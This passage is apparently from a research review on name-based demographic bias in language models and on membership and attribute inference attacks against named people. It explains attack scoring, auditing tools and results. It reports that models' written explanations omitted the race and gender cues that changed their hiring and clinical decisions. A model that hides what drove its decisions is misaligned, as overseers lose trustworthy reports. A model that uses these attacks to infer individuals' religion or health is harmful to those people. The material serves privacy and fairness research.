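A study of mythological figures is closer to the case of personal names. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, listed the figures who fill 27 roles, such as supreme sky god, in ten mythologies, including Greek, Finnish, Egyptian and Chinese. They gave 18 open models sentences that began with a figure's name and described the role without mentioning the culture. At each model's best layer, probes on the hidden states at the name identified the right culture for 61% to 88% of figures. Random guessing would be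 right 10% of the time, and a classifier given only the spelling of the names was right 60% of the time.

When the researchers named a culture and a role and asked for the figure, the same models gave the right name only 9% to 43% of the time. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models encode the cultural distinctions but often fail to express them. However, the probe goes from a name to one of ten cultures, while the question goes from a culture to a name the model must produce unaided. To make the tasks more alike, they also ran a multiple-choice version with ten figures to choose from:

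| Task | Average accuracy over 18 models |
|---|---|
| Probe identifies the culture from the name | 79% |
| Model picks the name from ten options | 67% |
| Model produces the name itself | 26% |

Letting the models choose from a list of options closed about three quarters of the gap. The largest Gemma model picked the right name 95% of the time, although the probe could identify the culture for only 69% of figures. The models were therefore using cultural information and mainly had trouble producing the right name. For privacy, this result is another reason not to treat a model's failure on an open question as proof that it lacks an attribute. The result does not show that models fail to use the attributes they encode at a name.

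### What changes when only the name changes

A name-swap experiment changes only the name in a text and compares the model's outputs. It works on closed models and measures the name's total effect on the output, but it can't separate the different routes by which the name has that effect.

The largest recent example is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. It inserted 200 first names into 211 short biographical texts and asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, collecting about 4 million answers. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for names typical of a minority minus the share for White names in the same texts. These are some of the average gaps:

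| Question about the person | Names | Gap in percentage points | Models with a gap in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | Arab | +7.6 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | Black | +3.1 | 19 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined? | Black | −6.0 | 18 of 19 |
| Aggressive? | Black | +1.2 | 18 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | Asian | +4.3 | 17 of 19 |
| Sociable? | Asian | −4.0 | 18 of 19 |

Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and minority group were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The agreement between models is more persuasive. If each model's gap were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 18 or more of the 19 leaning in a given direction would be about 1 in 26,000. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the models were trained on similar data and tested on the same names and texts.

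The experiment used names that were especially distinctive of each group, so more ambiguous names would probably have smaller effects. Names also had a much smaller effect than dialect. When the researcher rewrote texts in African American Vernacular English, the share that models judged professional in tone fell by 77 percentage points.

Otherwise similar names can differ in how many tokens they take. Nayeem and Rafiei found that this difference was associated with different internal probabilities for words like "excellent" and "worried" when the prompt concerned a fellowship, a job, a patient or a loan. Steering along these directions changed the models' later choices. Of the distinctively White names in the study, 47% were a single token in at least one model's vocabulary, compared with 18% of the distinctively Black names. Part of an apparent racial effect could therefore come from token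 count, or from how often each name appeared in the training data.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found no sign that the number of tokens mattered in a simpler task. They gave five small open models 300,000 choices between two first names to complete a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025." They then estimated how much each feature of a name changed the odds that the model would choose it:

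| Feature | Change in the odds, from the lowest to the highest model |
|---|---|
| Listed first rather than second | × 2.5 to × 22 |
| Female rather than male | × 1.3 to × 2.2 |
| Popular in the 1980s rather than the 2010s | × 0.9 to × 1.9 |
| More common | × 1.0 to × 1.8 |
| More typical of White people | × 0.9 to × 1.2 |

Multiplying the odds by 2.2 raises a 50% chance of choosing a name to 69%, while multiplying them by 1.2 raises it to 55%. Bhetwal and colleagues describe a general preference for White names, but in two of the five models the estimate went slightly the other way. The effect of age is hard to call a bias, since some sentences were about a 45th birthday or a 20-year school reunion. The task also forced the models to choose even when the sentence gave no reason to prefer either name, which can make a weak association look important. The order of the names had the largest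 effect, so an experiment that always listed one group first would produce a large but meaningless difference.

### Editing race and gender in hiring tasks

The strongest evidence that models use attributes suggested by names comes from hiring experiments. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were small. Adding realistic details, such as text from Meta's careers page, widened the gaps to as much as 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

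Karvonen and Marks then edited race and gender inside four open models. They calculated average hidden states for each group from a separate set of artificial scenarios, and used the difference to find a direction for race and another for gender. During the hiring task, they moved every hidden state to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. If hidden states for Black candidates average 3 along the race direction and those for White candidates average 1, the edit sets both to 2 and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

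After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gaps when the CVs were anonymous but mentioned membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college. The models still worked after the edit, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. They must therefore have been using something along these directions when they treated the groups differently. This may include more than race and gender, since any trait that differed between the groups in the artificial scenarios could have become part of the directions. The edit also covered every token and layer, so the result doesn't show that the decisive information was in the hidden state at the name.

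The models' written explanations did not reveal that demographic cues had affected their decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the demographic cue had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model did not mention race or gender in its reasoning for any of them.

An attribute can also affect a decision indirectly, by changing how competent a person seems. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences written by a beginner. They had users ask work-related questions and state their gender, race or income. These statements shifted the models' hidden states along the expertise direction, but the reading level of the answers varied much less, and mainly with income. The evidence for race and gender is less certain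 because the paper at one point describes those differences as not significant.

Steering along the same direction changed decisions about 111 CVs. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates without steering, 74.6% when the researchers steered towards expertise and 24.8% when they steered away from it. In Llama-3-8B, steering away from expertise cut the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. An internal difference can therefore have little visible effect on one kind of answer but lie along a direction that affects another. However, the experiment does not show that the natural differences between groups are large enough to change a hiring decision.

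Which group benefits also depends on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested rated women as more qualified and more hireable than men but recommended lower pay for them. An audit of hiring decisions alone would miss the disadvantage in pay.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested hiring decisions by 29 models in 177 occupations. Their candidate profiles stated race, gender and disability directly, so they could study disability, which names rarely reveal. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. When the researchers compared ten of these models with their versions from before that training,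 they found that the training had made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability.

In the early layers of Olmo-3-32B, one of the models studied, the training had hardly changed how much each attribute contributed to the decision. By the final layer, it had raised the contribution of being female or Black and lowered that of being disabled. The same training can therefore change the use of different sensitive attributes in opposite directions, so a reassuring result for race is weak evidence about health.

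### Edits in clinical tasks

In medicine, a patient's race or gender is sometimes relevant, so a change in the model's output isn't necessarily an error. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) took hospital notes about 1,000 women with anxiety and removed the words that revealed their gender. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct whether each patient was at risk of depression. While the model processed the question, they patched in the hidden state for "Male" or "Female" from a sentence such as "The patient is Male", at double strength. They did the same for "Black" and "White".

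| Comparison | Difference in predicted risk after patching | Difference when the prompt stated the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Black minus White | 8.25 points | 4.3 points |

For gender, patching in the attribute and stating it in words had similar effects. For race, patching had about twice the effect of stating it, which may mean that the patch exaggerated how much the model normally uses encoded race. But the patching figure is an average over four wordings of the question, with results that varied considerably, while the figure for stating race comes from a single wording.

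Gender was also easier to locate than race. Only 6% of the imaginary multiple sclerosis patients the model described were men. Patching "Male" into one middle layer at the end of the disease's name made all of them men, but only when the researchers at least doubled the patch's strength. To change a patient's race, they had to patch several neighbouring layers, and even then the results were less consistent. Hu and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they reversed the effect of neurons they had linked to race and ethnicity in three models. This changed some biased predictions but left substantial effects in place.

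Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a much larger effect in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In two Gemma-2 models, they found a feature that responded to mentions of African American patients. When they increased this feature, the share of patients the models flagged as likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

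The feature for Black patients also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Increasing it may therefore have directly introduced an association with violence, as well as changing the patient's race. That association is a serious problem in a medical model, but the 51- and 80-point figures do not measure how the model would respond to a doctor's note about a Black patient if no one had increased the feature.

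### Small effects and many decisions

Robbani's results and the name-swap experiments conflict less than they appear to. An identity swap that moves a survey prediction by a point or two has about as large an effect as many of the gaps in the annotation experiment. It looks negligible because Robbani compared it with the model's total error, which was large. The tasks also differ. A survey prediction depends mostly on the question, but a model judging whether a stranger is self-disciplined has little evidence, so a name can have more influence.

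Averages can also hide larger effects. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, adding details about the company to the prompt increased the gap in the same models from almost zero to around 10 points. A result for one prompt, whether or not it shows a gap, may therefore not hold for another.

None of these experiments shows that a model used a memorised fact about a particular person. The names in the hiring and annotation studies didn't belong to anyone the model could have read about, so their effects came from name cues. A direct test would edit the religion direction at the last token of each name in the matched pairs of well-known people proposed in the previous section, then check whether a difference in the references the model writes for them disappeared.

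Even a small effect can change the results for many people. If a screening tool considers 50,000 applicants from one group and a name cue changes its rate of favourable answers by 3 percentage points, about 1,500 applicants get a different result. Each of them would find this almost impossible to detect. If about half of all answers are favourable, a researcher would need roughly 4,400 answers for each group of names to have an 80% chance of finding a 3-point gap. If Valdenholt asked a chatbot for ten references under her own name and ten under another, she would learn almost nothing from the differences.

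## Membership and attribute inference attacks on named people

Researchers use two kinds of privacy attack to find out whether a model learned something from text about a real person. In membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether particular data was in the model's training set. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some facts about a person, such as their name and occupation, and uses the model to infer an unknown one, such as their religion.

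### The membership game

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines membership inference as a game. A referee draws a training set at random from a population of records, trains a model on it and tosses a coin. On heads, the referee picks a record from the training set. On tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the population. The attacker sees the record, can use the model, and must guess how the coin landed. Both kinds of record come from the same population, so the attacker can do better than chance only by using the model.

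The attacker's success is called the advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly calls members. The false-positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly calls members. An attacker who always answers "member" has both rates at 100%, and so an advantage of zero.

Two attackers with the same advantage can pose very different threats. Suppose a bold attacker flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members, while a cautious one flags 20.1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. Both have an advantage of 20 percentage points and give the right answer in 60% of games. Suppose they then examine records about 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 were in the training data. The bold attacker flags 6,000 members and 36,000 others, so 14% of the flags are right. The cautious attacker flags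 2,010 members and 90 others, so 96% of the flags are right.

Average accuracy hides this difference, so Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks performed poorly by this standard.

### How an attack scores a record

The simplest score is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of a text:

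loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is evidence of membership. Yeom and colleagues analysed an attacker who answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss. If the loss can never exceed *B*, then

advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / *B*

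The attack therefore works only to the extent that the model overfits, or does better on its training data than on new data. In tests on image classifiers, a similar attack needed only one query per record. When the classifier sorted photographs into 100 categories, 87% of the records that the attack called members were members. For handwritten digits the figure was 50.5%, barely better than chance. Yeom and colleagues also proved that someone who controls the training procedure can hide membership information even in a model that hardly overfits.

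Loss alone is a poor guide to whether a model trained on a text, because some texts are easy to predict. A standard legal notice may have a low loss in a model that never trained on it, while an unusual sentence may have a high loss even in a model that did. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that attacks that don't correct for difficulty cannot reliably tell such cases apart.

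Reference models provide the correction. In the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, researchers train many similar models, some with the record and some without it. They fit a normal distribution to the scores in each group and compare how well the two distributions explain the score from the model under attack:

likelihood ratio = *p*(score | trained with the record) / *p*(score | trained without it)

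In this hypothetical example, the losses in each group of reference models have a standard deviation of 0.2:

| Text | Loss in the model under attack | Average loss, trained without the text | Average loss, trained with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about Valdenholt's mosque | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 79 |
| A standard legal notice | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.03 |

The legal notice has a much lower loss but provides almost no evidence of membership, because every model predicts it well. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that no other test identifies more members than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-positive rate, provided the two distributions are correct. Training dozens of large language models to test one sentence would take an impractical amount of compute, so simpler attacks compare the sentence's loss with its loss under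 one other model, or with the loss on similar texts.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that such a score can't serve as proof against a company, because nobody outside the company can estimate the false-positive rate for a large commercial model. That would require knowing how the model would have scored the text without training on it, but outsiders don't know what the training data was or how the company selected it. The paper makes exceptions for random strings planted in advance, watermarked data, and data that can be extracted from the model.

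The false-positive rate of a membership inference test is known when the tested string was chosen at random, which is usually not true of personal attributes. Suppose Samira Valdenholt had put a random ten-digit number on her website. If a model never trained on the page, the chance that her number has a lower loss than 999 others drawn in the same way is 1 in 1,000. The same calculation doesn't work for her religion, because nobody chose it at random. A model that has never encountered her may still have a lower loss on "Samira Valdenholt is Muslim" than on "Samira Valdenholt is Lutheran" because of her first name.

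### Why testing a document does not answer a person's question

Most membership attacks on language models test whether a particular passage, article, book or dataset was in the training data. To use one, Valdenholt would need a copy of the newspaper profile that mentions her mosque, so she would have to know that the profile exists. A negative result would rule out only that article. The training data might still include another site's paraphrase of it, or separate pages that name her employer and her congregation.

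A positive result wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would show only that the model was trained on the profile. The model might have retained the passage about a bridge and nothing about the mosque. Two recent studies use units of membership closer to what a person wants to know.

### Testing one value in a known sentence

In *EL-MIA*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025) test whether a particular value filled a slot in a training sentence. The attacker already has the rest of the sentence, perhaps from a redacted document, and a list of candidates for the missing value. If the sentence is "[name] works at the Enron Corp.", the attacker might want to know whether the name was John Doe or John Smith.

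The sentences came from AI4Privacy, a public collection with labels for 56 types of personal detail. Satvaty and colleagues trained five Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, on these sentences for up to four passes through the data. To make non-members, they replaced the value under test with another of the same type and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. One version of the test used only replacements that appeared elsewhere in the training data, another used only replacements that did not, and a third used a mix of both.

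Their best attacks compare the candidate with five alternatives of the same type:

score = log *p*(candidate | sentence) − log [average *p*(alternative | sentence)]

The auditing tools WikiMem and LMP2 also rely on comparisons with alternative values. The strongest variant of the attack scored only the words after the slot, because a model that has memorised a sentence should predict those words better when the slot holds the correct value.

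The table shows results for the mixed version after one pass through the data. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for probes. Here it is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Chance is 50% for AUC and 5% for the last column.

| Model size | AUC, loss alone | AUC, best attack | Members caught at a 5% false-positive rate, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
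| 160 million | 51.1% | 55.6% | 7.8% |
| 410 million | 51.5% | 58.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 billion | 52.1% | 62.2% | 11.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 52.0% | 61.2% | 10.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 51.8% | 60.7% | 9.9% |

An attack that used only the model's loss was nearly useless. The best attack still missed almost nine in ten members of the training set, even against the 1-billion-parameter model. The attacks became more successful with each additional pass over the training data, and by the fourth pass larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

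The way the non-members were made could have inflated these scores. If "man" is replaced with "woman" in "Mr Patel, a 52-year-old man, asked for his records," any competent model assigns the sentence a lower probability, even if it never trained on the original. An attack could then succeed by detecting which value fits the sentence. Researchers could measure this effect by running the attack on the Pythia models before the extra training, when neither version of the sentence was a member, but the published results start after the first pass. Fit can't explain why the scores rose with later passes, because the sentences stayed the same.

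The model's familiarity with individual words may also have helped the attack a little. Against the 1-billion-weight model, the best attack had an AUC of 63.6% when the replacement values were new to the model and 60.6% when the model had trained on them. The lower figure is more relevant to a named person, because every model has encountered the words "Muslim" and "Lutheran", and the attack must determine whether the model has encountered either of them together with the person's name.

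The results for particular attributes are also modest. With the largest model, the best AUC after one pass was 64.9% for sex, 60.4% for age and 58.5% for date of birth. The 56 types did not include religion, ethnicity, health or political opinion.

At best, this kind of attack could prove that a model was trained on a sentence linking Valdenholt to a particular religion. It couldn't prove that the religion is an unqueried attribute, because the attacker writes each candidate religion into the prompt. The model might respond differently to "Muslim" after her name even if the hidden state at her name contained nothing about religion.

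### Testing whether a model has seen anything about a person

In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) use a much broader unit, asking whether any information about a person or organisation was in the training data. Their attacker sees only the text a model generates, as Valdenholt would with a commercial chatbot.

Zhu and Yang took 1,000 people with Wikipedia pages in RedPajama, a public collection of text used to train several open models. The attacker received each person's name and the first 20 other names, dates, places and similar items on the page as clues. The attacker then asked the model several times who the person was, using variations borrowed from police interviewing. Some versions reordered the clues or left some out. Others revealed them gradually, replaced one with a false clue, or varied the randomness of the model's replies. Zhu and Yang reasoned that a model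 with real information would give consistent accounts, so they measured how similar the replies were and trained classifiers to predict membership from the similarities.

Zhu and Yang invented each non-member by joining the first half of one person's name to the second half of another's and adding 20 clues from 20 different Wikipedia pages. They searched the public parts of RedPajama to check that these names and clues never occurred together.

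The attack looked far more successful than the one on single values. Against OpenLLaMA-7B, the best AUC for people was 0.97. The best true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 72.5%, but this rate is uncertain because the test set, a fifth of the data, had only about 200 non-members, and 1% of them is two people. The version that changed the order of the clues had the highest AUC but identified only 25% to 31% of members at that false-positive rate, depending on the classifier. Results were similar for four other models with 3 to 13 billion weights. For Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data is not public, the best AUC was 0.94.

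The invented people probably made the task much easier. A real footballer's clues might include three clubs, a manager and a national team. A model could use these to write the same plausible biography every time without having learned anything about the player. An invented person's clues might be a river, a bishop, a software company and a date in 1911, which don't suggest any consistent biography. The classifier may have learned to distinguish lists that make sense from lists that don't. Zhu and Yang report that Qwen often described the invented people's clues as "a random assortment of names and dates".

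Two other results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if clues helped a model retrieve real memories. The attack generally improved as the number of clues rose from 5 to 20, and the version that started with the name alone was one of the weakest. A fairer test would use people whose Wikipedia pages appeared after the model's training data ended, since their clues would be just as coherent. If the AUC fell towards 0.5, the original attack had mostly been measuring coherence.

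Zhu and Yang assume in their theoretical argument that a model never produces true facts about someone absent from its training data. They accept that real models make things up, but argue that invented details vary from one prompt to the next, so a consistency test filters them out. But a guess based on a name may not vary. A model could describe an unknown Samira as Muslim in every reply, which would pass the test as a sign of memory.

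The argument also assumes that the model can't look anything up, but many chatbots now search the web. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment embedded in a web page. If a chatbot finds Valdenholt's religion this way, its answer isn't evidence of what was in its training data.

Unlike the test of single values, this attack doesn't query a particular attribute. If a model mentioned Valdenholt's religion when asked only who she is, and none of the clues hinted at it, the model would have output an attribute that the prompt didn't request. But the attack scores only how similar the replies are, so consistent answers about bridges could equally produce a positive result.

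### When a correct answer is only imputation

The hardest problem in attribute inference is interpreting a correct answer. Statisticians have long filled gaps in records using patterns in the rest of the data, a method called imputation. An attacker who correctly infers that Valdenholt is Muslim may have done the same, using her first name.

Yeom and colleagues deal with this by comparing people in the training data with people outside it:

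attribute advantage = accuracy for people in the training data − accuracy for other people

If Samiras are usually Muslim, the attack will do well on both groups, and the pattern cancels out. Yeom and colleagues also describe an alternative that compares the attack with the best possible guess by someone who knows the population but can't access the model. They preferred the first definition because the alternative also counts success that comes from general patterns the model has learned, which pose no special risk to people in the training data.

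The first definition directly links attribute inference to membership inference. Suppose someone already knows Valdenholt's religion and wants to know whether her record was in the training data. They can run the attribute attack and answer "member" if it gets her religion right. This method's membership advantage equals the attribute advantage, so an attribute attack that works better on people in the training data also reveals who is in that data.

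Yeom and colleagues also found that the risk to people in the training data depends on how strongly the attribute affects the model's output. If religion has no effect on the output, the attacker learns nothing about anyone's religion. If it has a very large effect, the attacker can infer everyone's religion, whether or not the model trained on their records. The attacker's advantage against people in the training data, compared with people outside it, is greatest between these extremes.

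#### A worked example

Suppose an attack on a model correctly infers the religion of 83% of 1,000 people, all of whom were in the model's training data. Always guessing the most common religion would be right for 80% of them. Suppose the researchers also run the attack for each person on a model they trained in the same way but without that person's data, and the attack is then right for 82%.

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
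|---|---|---|
| Full model against the most common religion | 83 − 80 = 3 points | Everything the attack adds to a base-rate guess |
| Model without the person's data against the most common religion | 82 − 80 = 2 points | Patterns that don't depend on the person's own data, such as name cues |
| Full model against the model without the person's data | 83 − 82 = 1 point | The effect of including the person's own data |

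Only one percentage point of the 83% figure is evidence that the model leaked what it had learned from a person's own data, and even that point could be due to chance. Suppose the two versions gave different results for 30 people, and the full model was right for 20 of them and the other for 10. If including someone's data made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. With 10,000 people and the same proportions, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

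A small average can also hide serious leaks. The one point could come from ten people whose religion the model had memorised. These people may well belong to religious minorities, since guessing the most common religion already gives the right answer for everyone else. Removing their data might protect all ten completely while hardly changing the average.

None of these comparisons shows whether the attacker needed the model at all. To find out, researchers would have to test a classifier that uses only the names and public statistics. If it were also right for 82% of people, access to the model would add almost nothing. If it were right for only 80%, the model would improve the attacker's accuracy by three points, mostly because of what it had learned from other people's data.

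#### What happened in experiments

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attribute inference attacks with guesses made without the model, using small neural networks trained on American hospital and census records. For race in the census data, always choosing the most common value was right 78% of the time, imputation without the model 82%, and the best existing type of attack, which itself included imputation, 83%. Attacks that used only the model's outputs often did worse than choosing the most common value.

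Jayaraman and Evans then considered an attacker who wants only a short list of people from a minority. In the hospital data, 28% of patients were Hispanic. The attacker picked the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic, and the table shows the share who were. Both attacks in the table combine evidence from the model with imputation.

| Records the attacker has for comparison | Imputation without the model | Attack using the model's outputs | Attack using the model's neurons |
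|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 comparison records hardly needed the model. When the attacker had only 50, imputation did worse than picking patients at random, but the attack on the model's neurons still found 50 Hispanic patients out of 100. That attack identified the ten neurons whose activity correlated most closely with being Hispanic, much as a probe finds a pattern in hidden states. Looking inside a model can therefore reveal more than its outputs do, especially to someone who knows little about the population.

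But the model mostly revealed patterns in the population. On average, the attack on the neurons identified about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation would have missed. When the researchers removed these patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of them remained just as exposed, and about 11 others became newly exposed.

Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, didn't help either. With it, the attack on the neurons was about equally accurate for patients in the training data (49%) and other patients (48%), so the model leaked almost nothing by Yeom and colleagues' first definition. But for an attacker with 50 comparison records, the attack was still 22 percentage points more accurate than imputation.

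Some researchers don't consider it a privacy violation to infer things about people from population patterns. Jayaraman and Evans agree when the patterns are already public, but say that releasing the model adds to the risk when they aren't. They also point out that people can't prevent these inferences by withholding their own data.

These experiments used tables of records and small classifiers, so their percentages don't apply to language models or personal names. The same comparisons would be useful for language models, but retraining a large one without each person in turn is impractical. More practical substitutes are to test people who became publicly known only after the training data ended, as in the study of footballers proposed earlier, or to train small models with and without invented biographies.

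If the attacker asks for an attribute, even an attack that passes every comparison doesn't show that the model encodes the attribute without a query about it. The attack on the neurons has a similar limitation, because the attacker enters "Hispanic" in each record and observes how the network responds. To connect such a result to a model's unprompted encoding of a person's religion, a researcher would have to compare models trained with and without that person's data, using a probe at the last token of the person's name and a prompt that doesn't mention religion.

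### When the evidence is in the text and not the name

An attacker can also infer attributes without knowing a person's name, by giving a model the person's social media posts and asking it to guess the person's age, income or home town. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model could infer attributes such as location, income and education in a single pass through someone's writing. The model uses general knowledge to interpret details the posts might mention, such as a tram line, a rent increase or an exam, so it needn't have trained on anything about the author.

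Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built *GraphProfiler*, a system that extracts people, places, jobs and other details from each post, records how they are connected, and cites the posts behind each guess about a user's attributes. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it guessed eight attributes, including age, income and birthplace, for a set of artificial profiles and was right 86.7% of the time. Staab and colleagues' simpler method was right 88.7% of the time on the same profiles. For 208 real Reddit users, GraphProfiler was right about age 80.8% of the time and sex 88.5%.

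For a typical Reddit user, it cited only about 3% of their comments. GPT-4o was right 51.9% of the time when given only the cited comments, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random comments from that user. Coin tosses about sex alone would have produced a figure higher than 7.5%, so the model must often have given no usable answer. Removing the cited comments also reduced the success rate much more than removing random ones. This is good evidence that the guesses depended on the comments. Users can therefore respond by deleting or rewriting a few revealing comments, but Valdenholt can't do the same with a guess based on her first name.

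*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a personal assistant reveals about its user when it writes to other people. The researchers gave assistants an artificial user's stored history, including three records that pointed to a sensitive attribute such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or financial distress. The assistant then answered a routine message, for example about a hotel booking. A second model, playing the recipient, read the exchange and made three guesses about the user. An assistant might ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies without ever mentioning diabetes.

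Recipients can also guess correctly by luck, from how common an attribute is, or from other details in the history. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated each test without the three sensitive records and subtracted that success rate. The table shows results for tasks that didn't require the sensitive information, when the assistants were told to protect privacy. Each assistant wrote five replies per task, and a leak in any of them counted.

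| Assistant's model | Reply named the attribute | Recipient inferred it, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Current models can thus avoid naming an attribute and still reveal it by how they use it. Searching the replies for sensitive words would have missed nearly all the leaks from three of the five models. The experiment is also clear evidence that the records influenced the replies, since the recipient's success depended on whether the researchers included them. But the records were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that models use attributes they associate with a name.

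The two sources of evidence often occur together. If someone gives a model Valdenholt's posts with her name attached and it infers that she is Muslim, the inference could come from the posts, from her first name or from something the model memorised about her. Giving the model the same posts under several other names would show how much her name contributed, and changing only the surname would help to separate what the model associates with the first name Samira from what it associates with her.

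## Auditing what a model associates with a name

People can learn what a model associates with their own names by comparing its responses, using methods similar to those attackers use to learn about others. WikiMem makes these comparisons on models where an auditor can measure the probability of any sentence, which in practice means open models. LMP2, the tool that Staufer and colleagues tried with EU residents, adapts the method to commercial chat services. Both methods name the attribute in the prompt, so neither can show that the hidden state at a name contains an attribute the auditor didn't ask about.

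### How WikiMem ranks the possible answers

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a set of more than 5,000 probe sentences, which privacy researchers call canaries. Staufer built it from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, and kept 243 properties of people, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. Each property has a basic sentence with gaps for a name and a value, such as "[name]'s religion is [value]". A language model wrote 50 paraphrases of each, and Staufer kept the ten that a second model ranked highest for similar meaning and varied wording.

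To audit one fact, the auditor puts the person's name and the true value into a sentence, then repeats this with 100 wrong values taken from other people's Wikidata entries. The auditor measures the model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) for each version. This is the loss used in membership inference before it is divided by the number of tokens. A lower NLL means the model assigns the sentence a higher probability.

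A common value such as "Catholic" may have a low NLL after any name. WikiMem therefore compares the sentence with one about a generic subject ("This person's religion is Catholic") and with sentences about people whose names look similar:

score = [NLL(generic) − NLL(name)] − [NLL(generic) − average NLL(similar names)]

The first bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes when the model is given the person's name. The second bracket subtracts the increase that similar names produce. If the true value scores highest among the candidates, WikiMem counts the fact as memorised for that wording.

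Suppose that Samira Valdenholt is Lutheran. This hypothetical ranking has only four candidates, and the NLLs cover only the value, because the words before it are the same in every row:

| Religion | Generic person | Her name | Similar names | First bracket | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutheran | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Muslim | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Hindu | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
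| Catholic | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The model's most likely answer for her is "Muslim", at 41%, while "Lutheran" is at 5%. "Muslim" still ranks first in the generic comparison. But names like hers also make "Muslim" more likely, and after subtracting that effect, "Lutheran" ranks first. WikiMem would therefore count her religion as memorised, even though the model would usually get it wrong.

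WikiMem also measures how strong an association is. It calculates each candidate's lead over its best rival, then how many standard deviations the winner's lead is above the average. "Lutheran" leads by 0.3, and the other three candidates trail it by 0.3, 1.1 and 1.2, which gives "Lutheran" a strength of about 1.4.

The formula has two weaknesses. The generic sentence appears in both brackets with opposite signs. Staufer's full formula puts a weight on the second bracket but sets it to 1, so the generic sentence cancels out:

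score = average NLL(similar names) − NLL(name)

The correction therefore depends entirely on which similar names are used. Staufer's examples for Jane Doe include "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". "Enaj" is not recognisable as a woman's name, so subtracting its effect may leave much of the first-name cue in place. A variant that keeps the first name, such as "Samira Valdenhalt" for someone called Samira, would remove that cue more reliably.

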